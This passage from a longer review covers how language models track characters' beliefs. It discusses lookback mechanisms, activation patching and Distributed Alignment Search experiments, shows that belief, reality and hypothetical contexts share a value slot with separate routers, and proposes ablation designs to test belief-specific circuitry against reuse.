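Activation patching avoids the unnatural values that come from setting units to zero. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues used it to trace how a model gets from a story to its answer to a belief question. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Their study describes what information the model holds at each step and where that information goes next, whereas a localiser returns a list of units.

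### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Patching works best with pairs of stories that differ in only one respect, and most existing tests don't allow such pairs. In one BigToM story, someone opens a gate to release flood water, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, CausalToM, by filling four templates with 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The test question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

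The answer is "coffee". If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the answer is "unknown", because Bob neither filled the cup nor saw Carla fill it. Three of the templates add sentences about who can see whom. If the story includes "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the answer for Bob is also "coffee".

The characters in these stories either know what a container holds or have no belief about it, so the stories do not test false belief. Without the sentences about seeing, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt also states the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe.

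Even with the rules in the prompt, only three of 15 models scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about seeing, and Prakash and colleagues went on to study those three. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without those sentences and 31% with them.

### Two lookups for one answer

A transformer processes the story before the question, so when it reaches "coffee", nothing yet indicates whether the question will be about Carla, Bob, the bottle or the cup. Prakash and colleagues found that the models label the parts of the story so that they can retrieve them later. The researchers call this pattern a lookback.

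A lookback works much like a cloakroom. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to the guest, then later matches the halves to find the right coat. The half on the coat corresponds to the address, the guest's half to the pointer and the coat to the payload.

Attention heads match the pointer, which supplies the query vector *q*, to the address, which supplies the key vector *k*. The weight a head gives to an earlier token is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the dimension of these vectors. When the pointer and address match, *q*·*k* is large, and the head copies the payload from the token that holds the address.

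The numbers on the tickets are ordering IDs, which record whether something came first or second among things of its kind. Bob is the first character and Carla the second. The bottle and the beer are the first container and drink, and the cup and the coffee are the second. Bob's ordering ID would be the same if his name were David.

For the question about Carla's cup, the model goes through these steps:

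1. As it processes the story, it labels Carla as the second character and the cup as the second container.
2. It copies both labels to the word "coffee", which also carries its own label as the second drink.
3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" receive the same labels as before, and these pass to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
4. In the binding lookback, attention at the colon finds the drink that carries both labels and brings back its ordering ID, "second drink".
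5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" serves as a new pointer, which brings back the word "coffee".

There is good evidence that the model fetches a label and then uses it to fetch the word.

### A patch that produces a third answer

Suppose the original is the story about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The donor story reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, and the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues ran the model on both stories, then replaced the original run's activation at the final colon with the donor run's, one layer at a time.

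If that activation held the answer itself, the model would now say "tea". If it held nothing relevant, the model would still say "coffee". If it held an ordering ID, the model should say "beer", which neither run gives on its own. Carla's drink comes first in the donor story, so the activation would stand for "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is Bob's beer.

Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, consistently answered "beer" when researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52. When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The pointer is therefore in place from layer 34, and the model replaces it with the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

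The "beer" result is hard to explain otherwise. The donor story doesn't mention beer, so the patch could not have copied the word from it, and general damage would not consistently produce the same wrong answer. Small subspaces were enough to produce both effects. In an earlier preprint, Prakash and colleagues reported that they had about 9 and 30 dimensions, out of the 8,192 in each activation.

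The researchers tested the binding lookback with a donor story that used the same words but told Carla's part first. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the donor story. This changed only the labels, but the model now answered "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

Another experiment changed the labels on the characters and containers. The labels on the drinks and in the question both derive from these, so they should still match after the change, leaving the answer the same. The answer did stay the same. When the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched to "beer".

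| Place in the prompt | Layers in Llama-3-70B | Information found there |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 | Their ordering IDs |
| Drinks in the story | 33–38 | The character's and container's IDs, with the drink's own ID |
| Final colon | 34–52 | The ordering ID of the right drink |
| Final colon | After 56 | The drink itself |

### When Bob can see Carla

If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model cannot use binding alone to determine what he believes the cup contains, because no drink carries the labels for both Bob and the cup. The model has to use what it stored about Carla to answer the question about Bob.

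Prakash and colleagues propose that the model does this with a visibility lookback. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another is passed to the question as a pointer. When the two match, attention retrieves information about the character Bob observed.

To test this, they used original stories in which neither character could see the other, so the answer was "unknown", and donor stories in which the character in the question could see the other. The drinks also differed between the stories. In the preprint's example, the donor had water and the original had coffee, and a patch succeeded only if the answer changed to "coffee". The patch therefore had to let the model use the other character's drink without supplying a drink itself.

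Patching the sentences about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the lookback happens in these layers, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves them mismatched.

This is plausible, but less convincing than the "beer" result. Attention heads might instead copy the visibility information into the question gradually over several layers. Each patch alone would then capture only part of that information, which could produce a similar gap. The patches also changed "cannot" to "can", so some of the effect might come from a signal for negation that has little to do with seeing.

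It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. When the researchers blocked attention from the second sentence about seeing to earlier sentences, the patches succeeded less often, so the model seems to use those earlier sentences when processing that one. The researchers suspect that the lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character. But in a story with two characters, a model could answer correctly by treating "Bob can observe Carla's actions" as "Bob can observe everything". Stories with three characters would distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models reliably answered visibility questions about them.

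### The same steps in stories without minds

Most of this mechanism resembles what researchers had already found in texts unrelated to belief. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA-30B marks each person and the matching country with vectors that represent the same label, which they call a binding ID.

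When the researchers swapped the labels on the two countries, the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice, and its accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the labels on the people, each person's label matched their own country's again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%.

Feng and Steinhardt also checked whether different tasks share these labels. Binding vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on passages about three people, compared with 88% for vectors from the task about people and 31% for random vectors. So the labels are at least partly independent of the subject, although one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

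Ordering IDs are not specific to belief. The term comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, where the main task involves only objects in boxes. The model reads that the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H, and so on for seven boxes. Dai et al. found a direction in Llama-2-7B's activations along which the boxes are arranged in the order they were mentioned. Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer that Box Z contains the stone, and moving it two steps changed the answer to the map.

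The answer lookback also has a close precedent. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same first author, found a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B that matched the full model's 66% accuracy on a similar box task, where guessing gives 14%. Several groups of heads pass on the position of the box the question asks about, and the last group uses it to find the right object. As in the story about Carla, the model finds the position before the word. The same circuit also accounted for most of the performance of versions of the model fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic.

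The binding lookback differs in that the model has to match both a character and a container in CausalToM, whereas a box label alone identifies what the box holds. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found similar two-part labels in texts without beliefs. If Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, the model needs both the person and the relation to pick the right city. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations for such words form a grid, with the person along one direction and the relation along another. Shifting the activations towards a neighbouring cell raised the score of that cell's answer. Two-part labels are therefore not specific to belief either, though in this study one part is a relation rather than a second object.

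These parallels show that belief questions need the same kinds of computation as questions about boxes and cities. The studies don't establish that one model uses the same components for both, because they used different models and did not patch a binding from a box story into a belief story. Still, it would be surprising if a model with general machinery for binding and retrieval learned a second copy for belief stories. The parallels are therefore evidence against the view that every step is specialised for belief, but they don't distinguish full reuse from the mixed account, in which only the selection step is specific to belief.

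The ordering IDs may matter less in longer stories. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of paired or grouped items. With 20 groups, position alone reliably determined the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of one small model's answers. The models also used the word in the question to find its partner, or a pointer that led directly to the answer word. An account based on stories with two or three characters is therefore probably incomplete. The missing mechanisms may be just as general, though, since they also appeared in tasks about boxes and music.

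### Whether seeing is just another relation

The visibility lookback is the best candidate for a belief-specific step, because the box tasks never require the model to work out who has access to which facts. But "Bob can observe Carla's actions" might work like any other relation that leads from one thing to another. For example, if Jose is staying with Carla and Carla lives in Berlin, the model has to go from Jose to Carla to find out where Jose is staying.

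An experiment with two ledgers could separate these possibilities. Ledger A lists beer for the bottle, and Ledger B lists coffee for the cup. The model has to say what Ledger A lists for the cup. The right answer is "coffee" in the version that adds "Ledger A copies Ledger B's entries", and "unknown" in the version where Ledger A does not copy them.

Researchers would patch the activations for the copying sentence, in layers 10 to 23, into a story where Bob cannot observe Carla. If the model then answered that Bob believes the cup contains coffee, its signal for seeing would be interchangeable with its signal for copying. That would be strong evidence that the visibility step is not specific to belief.

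The test would need two comparison donor sentences. One should describe seeing in different words, such as "Bob watches Carla through the kitchen window", to show how much a change of wording alone weakens the patch. The other should state an irrelevant relation, such as "Ledger A is heavier than Ledger B". If patching from that sentence also changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee", the patch would only be removing the "cannot".

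If the reworded sentence about seeing worked and the ledger sentence did not, the visibility step would look specific to seeing or to minds. Researchers could then block the attention heads that carry visibility information between layers 24 and 31 and check whether the model still answered the ledger questions. If it did, but failed the questions about Bob, this step would meet the definition of specialisation.

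### How far the finding extends

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, although in those models they patched whole activations and did not look for subspaces. The binding and answer lookbacks also appeared when Qwen2.5-14B read stories with three characters and no sentences about seeing.

Their test on BigToM is more important because its characters can hold false beliefs, as Noor does about the milk. In Llama-3-70B, the pointer appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the layers in CausalToM. Patching the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment with BigToM's stories.

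The steps were similar in the two datasets, but the information was held in different subspaces. This may partly reflect the method, which searches for a small, sufficient set of directions and could find a different set each time. If the difference is real, a monitor trained to read beliefs in one kind of story might fail on another. The difference also complicates the ledger experiment, because a patch's failure to transfer from ledgers to beliefs means little unless patches transfer between different kinds of belief story.

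All the patching experiments used stories that the model had answered correctly, so they explain only its correct answers. The "tea" result held in all 80 cases, so its true failure rate is probably below 4%, but this estimate applies only to stories built from the same few templates.

CausalToM has no non-mental condition, which is a bigger limitation for the question of dedicated circuitry. Prakash and colleagues traced where information sits and when it moves, and identified likely attention heads by how well their weights aligned with the relevant subspaces. They did not test whether removing those heads changes the model's answers to questions about boxes or photographs.

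*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a 2026 study of smaller models, supports the importance of visibility. Changing which event a character had seen changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases but had almost no effect on beliefs that the text stated outright, although both kinds of belief end up in the same store. The stories were a few plain sentences, such as "Carol sees Anna but not Ben", without CausalToM's rules about how beliefs form, so models don't need those rules to take account of what a character saw. But the study cites the lookback account to explain how models infer such beliefs, so it supports the individual steps only indirectly.

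## Comparing belief with photographs, pictures and hypotheticals inside models

Prakash and colleagues traced how a model answers questions about what Carla believes, but did not test it on matching questions about photographs or other records. Three studies from the summer of 2026 make that comparison. One looked for attention heads that matter for both beliefs and photographs. The other two trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as belief, and tested whether it worked in another.

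### Heads that track an outdated belief or photograph

In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) applied the neuroscientists' contrast between beliefs and photographs to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Matched sets of prompts varied what a character believed, how things really were and which answer was correct.

Sahin combined causal mediation analysis with representational similarity analysis. The first uses activation patching to measure how much a component, such as one attention head, contributes to the answer. The second compares a component's activations across many prompts. If a head tracks mismatches, for example, its activations should be similar in two stories with an outdated belief, even if the answer is "cupboard" in one and "drawer" in the other.

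A group of heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier representation differed from the current state of the world. These heads affected the model's answers whether the representation was a belief or a photograph, although the photograph prompts included no character. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting such differences. Sahin also concludes that the results count against both memorised stories and circuitry specialised for minds.

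The result is hard to reconcile with specialisation at every step. But heads can matter for both kinds of question and still matter more for one than the other. If removing them lowered scores by 40 points on belief questions and 10 points on photograph questions, they would still nearly count as specialised.

General heads also don't rule out belief-specific ones elsewhere. A head that registers whether Jenny watched the move would have no role in a photograph story, so a search for heads that track mismatches could miss it. The evidence against memorisation is good but incomplete, because psychologists have published false-photograph stories for decades and a model's training data may include some of those too.

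### Swapping part of an activation

The other two studies used Distributed Alignment Search, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis. Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation or chosen units within it, which works badly when each unit mixes several pieces of information. Distributed Alignment Search rotates the activation so that the information of interest has its own coordinates, then swaps those coordinates and rotates the result back.

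*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a tiny network that computes whether two statements are both true. The network receives 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one, then rotates the pair of numbers by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units depends on both statements. It then adds the units, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "both true" if the result is above zero.

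Suppose the first statement is false and the second is true. A researcher wants to copy only the first statement's truth value, "true", from a donor run. If the swap works, the network should answer "both true".

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (false, true) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | Not both true |
| Donor (true, true) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Both true |
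| Original with the donor's unit 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | Not both true |
| Original with the donor's first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | Both true |

Copying unit 1 fails because unit 2 also carries some of the information about the first statement. Undoing the 20-degree rotation turns the original into (0, 1) and the donor into (1, 1). Copying the donor's first coordinate into the original then gives (1, 1), and reapplying the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28).

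The right rotation is obvious from this network's weights, but in a language model researchers have to learn it. They decide what answer each swap should produce, and a training procedure adjusts the rotation, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the swaps produce those answers as often as possible. The researchers then test the rotation on new prompts and compare the results with those from a random subspace of the same size.

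### One slot for Anna's colour and the real one

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* applied the method to prompts like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". The model should answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the world. The same three researchers wrote the companion study (Steele and colleagues), which covers contexts other than belief.

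They first looked at the colour words. If a donor prompt says that Anna believes the cup is green, swapping the right subspace at the word for the believed colour should change the answer about Anna to "green". They trained a subspace to do that and then used it, without further training, to change the model's answer about the real colour.

A subspace found for one kind of answer controlled the other kind almost as well. The transfer score is the subspace's control over the second kind as a share of its control over the first, and a random subspace scores 0. The score was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. The result held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and the score in Qwen2.5-14B was 0.94 when the prompts were about materials instead of colours.

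This subspace is the value slot, which holds only the content. These models don't store the colour Anna believes (blue) separately from the actual colour (red), as they would if every step were specialised for belief.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, a linear probe on the colour words distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in layers 1 to 28. This is unsurprising, since the words just before the colour already indicate which kind it is. The information is present at the colour word, but the subspace that controls the answer doesn't separate the two kinds. A researcher who ran only the probe could easily have concluded that the model stores beliefs separately.

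### A router for belief and a router for reality

The model answers differently about Anna and the world, so it must separate them somewhere. The researchers found that it does this at the last token of the question.

Suppose the original prompt is again about Anna's cup, and the model would normally answer its question with the real colour, "red". The donor prompt is about a different object in a different colour, such as a bowl that Ben believes is green. The researchers copied a small part of the donor's activation at its final token into the same place in the original. The model would now say "green" if that part carried a colour, or "blue" if it carried an instruction to report the belief.

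The model switched to the original prompt's believed colour in every case, never to the donor's colour. Patching from a donor about reality had the reverse effect, switching the answer from the believed colour to the real one. As with the "beer" result in the lookback experiments, neither the original run nor the donor run had given the patched run's answer, so the patch can't have copied it.

Switching answers to reality and switching them to the belief used different subspaces, which the researchers call routers. Each router was poor at making the other's switch. In the three main models, the wrong router achieved at most 16% of the right one's effect. The highest figure the paper reports for any model is 28%, just under the 30% limit the researchers had set for calling the routers separate. They set that limit before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, but apparently after some of the Qwen runs.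 The exact limit hardly matters, though, because the figure for Mistral and OLMo-2 was 1% or less.

The researchers also removed each router from ordinary runs, with no donor involved.

| Model | Correct about the belief | Without the matching router | Correct about reality | Without the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 96% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 0% | 77% | 2% |

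With the belief router removed, the models tended to give the real colour when asked about Anna, much as three-year-olds do in false-belief tasks. Removing the mismatched router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect. The models therefore rely on these subspaces in normal use, which a successful swap alone would not prove.

One check failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief signal into a question that the model already answered with the belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers. The donor activations probably carry something besides the routing signal.

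A router that the model needs for questions about Anna's belief, but not for questions about the real colour, may not be dedicated to belief. Questions about the real colour are a weak control because their answers never differ from reality. The router might equally well select what a painting shows. Neuroscientists would have had the same problem if they had compared belief stories only with questions about where the chocolate is now.

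### From hypotheticals to beliefs

Steele and colleagues tested this with nine ways of describing something that differs from the present facts: a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility and reported speech. For example, a flower might be red in reality and purple in a painting. They could read both the real colour and the alternative with probes in all nine cases.

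The swaps used a smaller set of five types. A subspace was trained on one type and applied unchanged to the other four. For example, a subspace trained on "if things were different, the flower would be white" also worked on "Alice believes the flower is green" and "yesterday the flower was blue".

The raw success rates should be compared with a baseline. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying a single random direction switched 58% of answers to the alternative colour, because such a large swap can also copy some of the donor's colour. A direction built by hand from the average difference between contexts did no better. A single learned direction switched 88% of answers, and a learned four-dimensional subspace switched all of them.

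The researchers therefore report a transfer index:

transfer index = (*c* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*)

Here *c* is the share of answers that switch when researchers apply a subspace to a new type of context, *r* is the share that switch with a random subspace, and *w* is the share that switch in the type the subspace was trained on. An index of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well on the new type as on its training type. For example, if a subspace switches 83% of answers in a new type and 100% in its training type, and a random subspace switches 37%, the index is 0.46/0.63, or 0.73.

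| Model | Switched in the subspace's own type | Switched in other types | Average transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat values of 0.7 or more as evidence of one shared mechanism. All three averages meet that threshold, but the ranges for Qwen and Falcon3 extend below it. In those two models, more than a quarter of a subspace's control over its own type did not transfer to the other types, so part of the mechanism may differ between types. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well in all three models.

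Belief did not stand out from the other types. The types did fall into loose families, and a probe trained on one type worked better on others in its family, such as past and yesterday. But beliefs and hypotheticals were no further apart than types from different families usually were, and in the swaps they transferred to each other slightly better than average.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each of the smaller families had only two members. The probes could detect differences of 0.16 or more between families, so they could have missed a smaller difference that set belief apart. The prompts also didn't test whether one name for a thing can replace another, as when Jenny doesn't know that the fridge is Alan's birthday present. Beliefs might need special treatment in such cases, if they need it anywhere.

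The models' size is a more serious problem. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that these same three models could not reliably infer a character's belief from what the character had seen. Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards the most recent event, Falcon3-3B was unreliable, and Pythia-2.8B followed the most recent event. Pythia also has the highest transfer index.

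So the transfer results concern beliefs that the text states outright, in models that are poor at inferring them. Larger models might still use a common router for beliefs and hypotheticals, but the researchers did not measure the index in them. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, they showed only that separate routers select between a painting and reality, as they had found for belief and reality.

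The attention heads that write the answer differed more across context types than the subspaces did. The eight heads that contributed most for paintings were all different from the eight that contributed most for reality. Other pairs of types shared some heads, and the overlap varied from model to model. The contexts therefore mainly share the form of the signal that selects a value, and some of the heads that act on it may be specific to one type.

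### Beliefs the model has to work out

When the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, the model only has to recall that belief. Classic false-belief tasks are harder because the model has to infer the belief from what the character saw. The experiments in the previous section, which swapped what a character saw, showed that models with 7 and 14 billion parameters do make that inference.

Models represent inferred beliefs and directly stated beliefs in much the same place. In base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 74% to 100% of its normal control over the other. Instruction tuning made this transfer less even. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for stated beliefs had only 47% of its normal control over inferred beliefs, while the subspace for inferred beliefs had 89% over stated ones.

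Beliefs can also change after the text has stated them. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini 80 prompts that stated Anna's belief about an object's colour and then described someone repainting the object. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when she saw the repainting and kept the old one 84% of the time when she didn't. A photograph needs no such updating. Working out how an event changes someone's belief is therefore the best remaining candidate for a belief-specific step. The visibility lookback may perform it, but these experiments changed the text and did not locate the components responsible.

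Steele and colleagues come closest to testing whether this step is general. They used prompts that don't state what a painting shows, so the model has to derive it from the source the painting depicts. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on inferred beliefs almost completely controlled (99.6%) the derived contents of paintings.

Subspaces generally transferred better to another type of context when the model had reached the value in the same way, averaging 0.88, compared with 0.72 when one value was stated and the other derived. So a belief inferred from sight and a picture inferred from its source leave similar traces in the model. But the swap took place at the colour word, after the model had done the inference, so two different processes could have left results in the same format.

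### Whether the model uses what the training finds

Distributed Alignment Search learns which directions to swap, so it might find directions that can control an answer but play no part in how the model normally reaches it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an extreme version of this problem arises if researchers may transform activations in any reversible way, however complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, they can then match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

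Their experiments with language models used the same kind of names task as Merullo and colleagues, in which Robert gives someone a ring and the model has to supply "Matthew". They tested an algorithm that works out the order in which the names appear and then chooses a name. With a flexible enough transformation, they could make Pythia models behave as if the models used this algorithm in almost every test, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

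The theorem does not cover the method that Steele, Wen and Han used, which allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that a transformation of this simpler kind followed the model's real ability more closely during training. But it sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have added some ability that the model lacked. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues had found that the method could not create new behaviour in small random networks, but partly succeeded when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The activations of language models have thousands of units, so the method has many possible rotations to search.

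*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* answers this objection with its ablation results. If the model ignored the router direction, removing it from an ordinary run should have had no effect, but removing it changed almost every answer. This is a good reply for the routers in OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, but it doesn't cover the value slot or the transfer between beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals, because the researchers did not remove those subspaces from ordinary runs.

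A subspace that merely exploited quirks of hypothetical sentences should fail on sentences about belief, so testing transfer provides some protection against being misled by one. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible transformations failed on names that had not appeared in training, which is a sign of overfitting. However, simple templates with a small set of colours are an easier test than ordinary prose. The belief router still worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced", in the one model where the researchers tried it.

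A subspace can also control what a model reports without controlling what it infers. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule that sends blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Swapping the reported-colour subspace always changed the colour the model named but never the recipient. Swapping a second subspace, trained on the recipient, always changed the recipient and changed the named colour in 32% of cases. Falcon3-3B showed the same split, but more weakly.

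Many false-belief questions ask what a character will do, but the router and value slot were found with questions about what colour Anna thinks the cup is. They might not control the model's prediction of which cup she will pick up.

### Separate from reality but not from fiction

The belief and reality routers barely overlap, but a subspace trained on hypotheticals largely works on beliefs. These findings are compatible if the main division is between the actual world and everything else. A router for Anna's belief would then carry a signal like "report the alternative", which would also work for a painting or for how things were last week, while the router for reality would carry a different signal.

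Mismatch-tracking heads like those Sahin describes would fit into such a system, although they do a different job from the routers. The heads could signal that Jenny's belief differs from the world in the story, and a router could then select which of the two to report, depending on the question. The two lines of work come from separate groups and used different methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another result from either group would be.

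Among the predictions set out earlier, these findings best fit full reuse. The value slot works for beliefs and for reality, the selection signal mostly carries over between types of context, and the mismatch-tracking heads matter for both beliefs and photographs. Specialisation at every step now looks very unlikely in these models. The mixed account also looks less likely, since it predicted that the signal for selecting someone's belief would not work elsewhere. A narrower version remains possible, in which the step that infers what a person believes from what they saw is specific to beliefs.

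Models could also have belief-specific circuitry that is used in stories with several alternatives to reality. Most of the transfer tests involved only one alternative, so a signal to report the alternative was enough to identify the answer. If Jenny believes the chocolate is in the drawer, her photograph shows it in the cupboard, and it is really in the fridge, that signal would not determine which location to report.

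Models seem able to form more precise routers when a prompt requires them. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, with no transfer between them, although both used the same value slot. They found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph and a photograph of a painting, so the ability to form a new router isn't specific to minds. But they did not test whether the routers for a belief and a photograph would separate if both appeared in one story. They also did not test whether a model can still report what a picture shows after its belief router is removed, so it is still unknown whether that router is necessary for anything other than beliefs.

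## How to test for specialisation against reuse

The most direct test of specialisation is to remove a component that a model needs for belief questions and check whether the model can still answer matched questions about photographs. Researchers have run parts of this test. A complete version must also rule out other reasons why the removal might harm belief answers more, such as the belief questions being harder or the choice of component producing the difference by chance.

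### Stories that differ in one thing at a time

A test can start with a story in which the chocolate is in the cupboard and Alan moves it to the fridge. At some point, either Jenny looks at the chocolate and leaves, or a camera photographs it and switches off. The model then completes "Jenny thinks the chocolate is in the" or "The picture shows the chocolate in the".

| Source of the information | Timing | Right answer |
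|---|---|---|
| Jenny looks | Before the move | Cupboard |
| Jenny looks | After the move | Fridge |
| The camera takes a picture | Before the move | Cupboard |
| The camera takes a picture | After the move | Fridge |

Swapping the cupboard and the fridge gives four more versions, so each story has eight. A model that always names the first location, or always names the latest, gets half of them right. A head that responds only to the word "cupboard" will be about as active for Jenny as for the camera.

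A story should count as correct only if the model gets both the outdated and the current version right. Otherwise, a shift towards naming the current location, like the one in Phi-3.5-mini, will look like a loss of false-belief reasoning. A more sensitive score is the log-odds of "cupboard" over "fridge" when Jenny looks before the move, minus the same log-odds when she looks after it. The subtraction cancels any general preference for either word.

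Other conditions narrow down what a shared part does:

- **False signs:** a label on the cupboard still reads "chocolate" after the move. Unlike an old photograph, the label is wrong about the present.
- **Hypotheticals:** if Alan had not moved the chocolate, it would be in the cupboard. This gives an alternative to reality without anything that represents it.
- **Plain tracking:** the model says where the chocolate is now, or where it was at first.
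- **Three locations:** Jenny's belief, the photograph and reality all differ, so a signal to report "the alternative" is not enough.
- **Updates:** Jenny may or may not see the move through the window. The matching physical story has a webcam whose picture may or may not refresh.

The intact model should score about equally well on belief and photograph questions, with both scores high but below 100%. If it scores higher on photograph questions, researchers can drop stories, removing all eight versions of each, until the scores match. The wording should also vary, because "thinks" never appears in a photograph question. Some belief questions could ask where Jenny will look, and some photograph stories should mention that Jenny owns the camera.

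Stories written by a language model need an extra check. When Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their GPT-5 stories with the originals from brain imaging, the descriptions of people stood out because the originals covered only appearance, while the new ones also covered other subjects.

### Choosing heads on one half and testing on the other

Qwen3-14B has 1,600 attention heads. Picking the 20 whose removal does the most damage to belief answers tends to select heads whose measured effect was large partly by chance, just as picking the most responsive voxels does in brain imaging. Researchers should therefore choose heads using half of the stories and measure the effect of removing them on the other half. All versions of a story should go in the same half, and some wordings should appear only in the test half.

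Researchers should list the heads used for beliefs and the heads used for photographs, then separate out those that appear on both lists. Appearing on only one list is weak evidence that a head is specialised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* divided the circuits for six tasks into shared and exclusive components. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, but removing those exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

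*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ran a small version of this procedure on GPT-2 small. It used 100 examples of a copying task to pick the five most important heads, then tested them on 100 more. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

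The heads mattered for copying but were not clearly specific to it. They also affected arithmetic, and the gap between the two effects was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). The gap shrank further in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274). Specialisation means affecting one task more than another, so testing for it requires comparing this gap with the gap for random heads.

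One random control set is not enough. When Steele and colleagues steered a model along random directions, the share of answers that switched ranged from 2% to 57% across three draws under the same protocol.

### An invented ablation

Suppose two models both score 90% on beliefs and 88% on photographs (all the figures here are invented). Researchers remove the heads that appeared only on the belief list.

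| | Belief | Photograph | Difference between the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, intact | 90% | 88% | |
| Model A, belief heads removed | 60% | 86% | 30 − 2 = 28 points |
| Model B, belief heads removed | 60% | 59% | 30 − 29 = 1 point |

Testing only beliefs would lead to the same conclusion about both models, but the photograph scores suggest that model A has specialised heads and model B has reused ones.

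With 400 stories of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points for model A and 7 for model B, if few answers change from wrong to right. Model A's 28-point difference is well above zero. Model B's true difference could be from −6 to 8 points, which supports reuse only if the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of, say, 10 points was too small to matter. Reducing model B's margin to 5 points would take nearly 800 stories of each kind, and more if many share a template.

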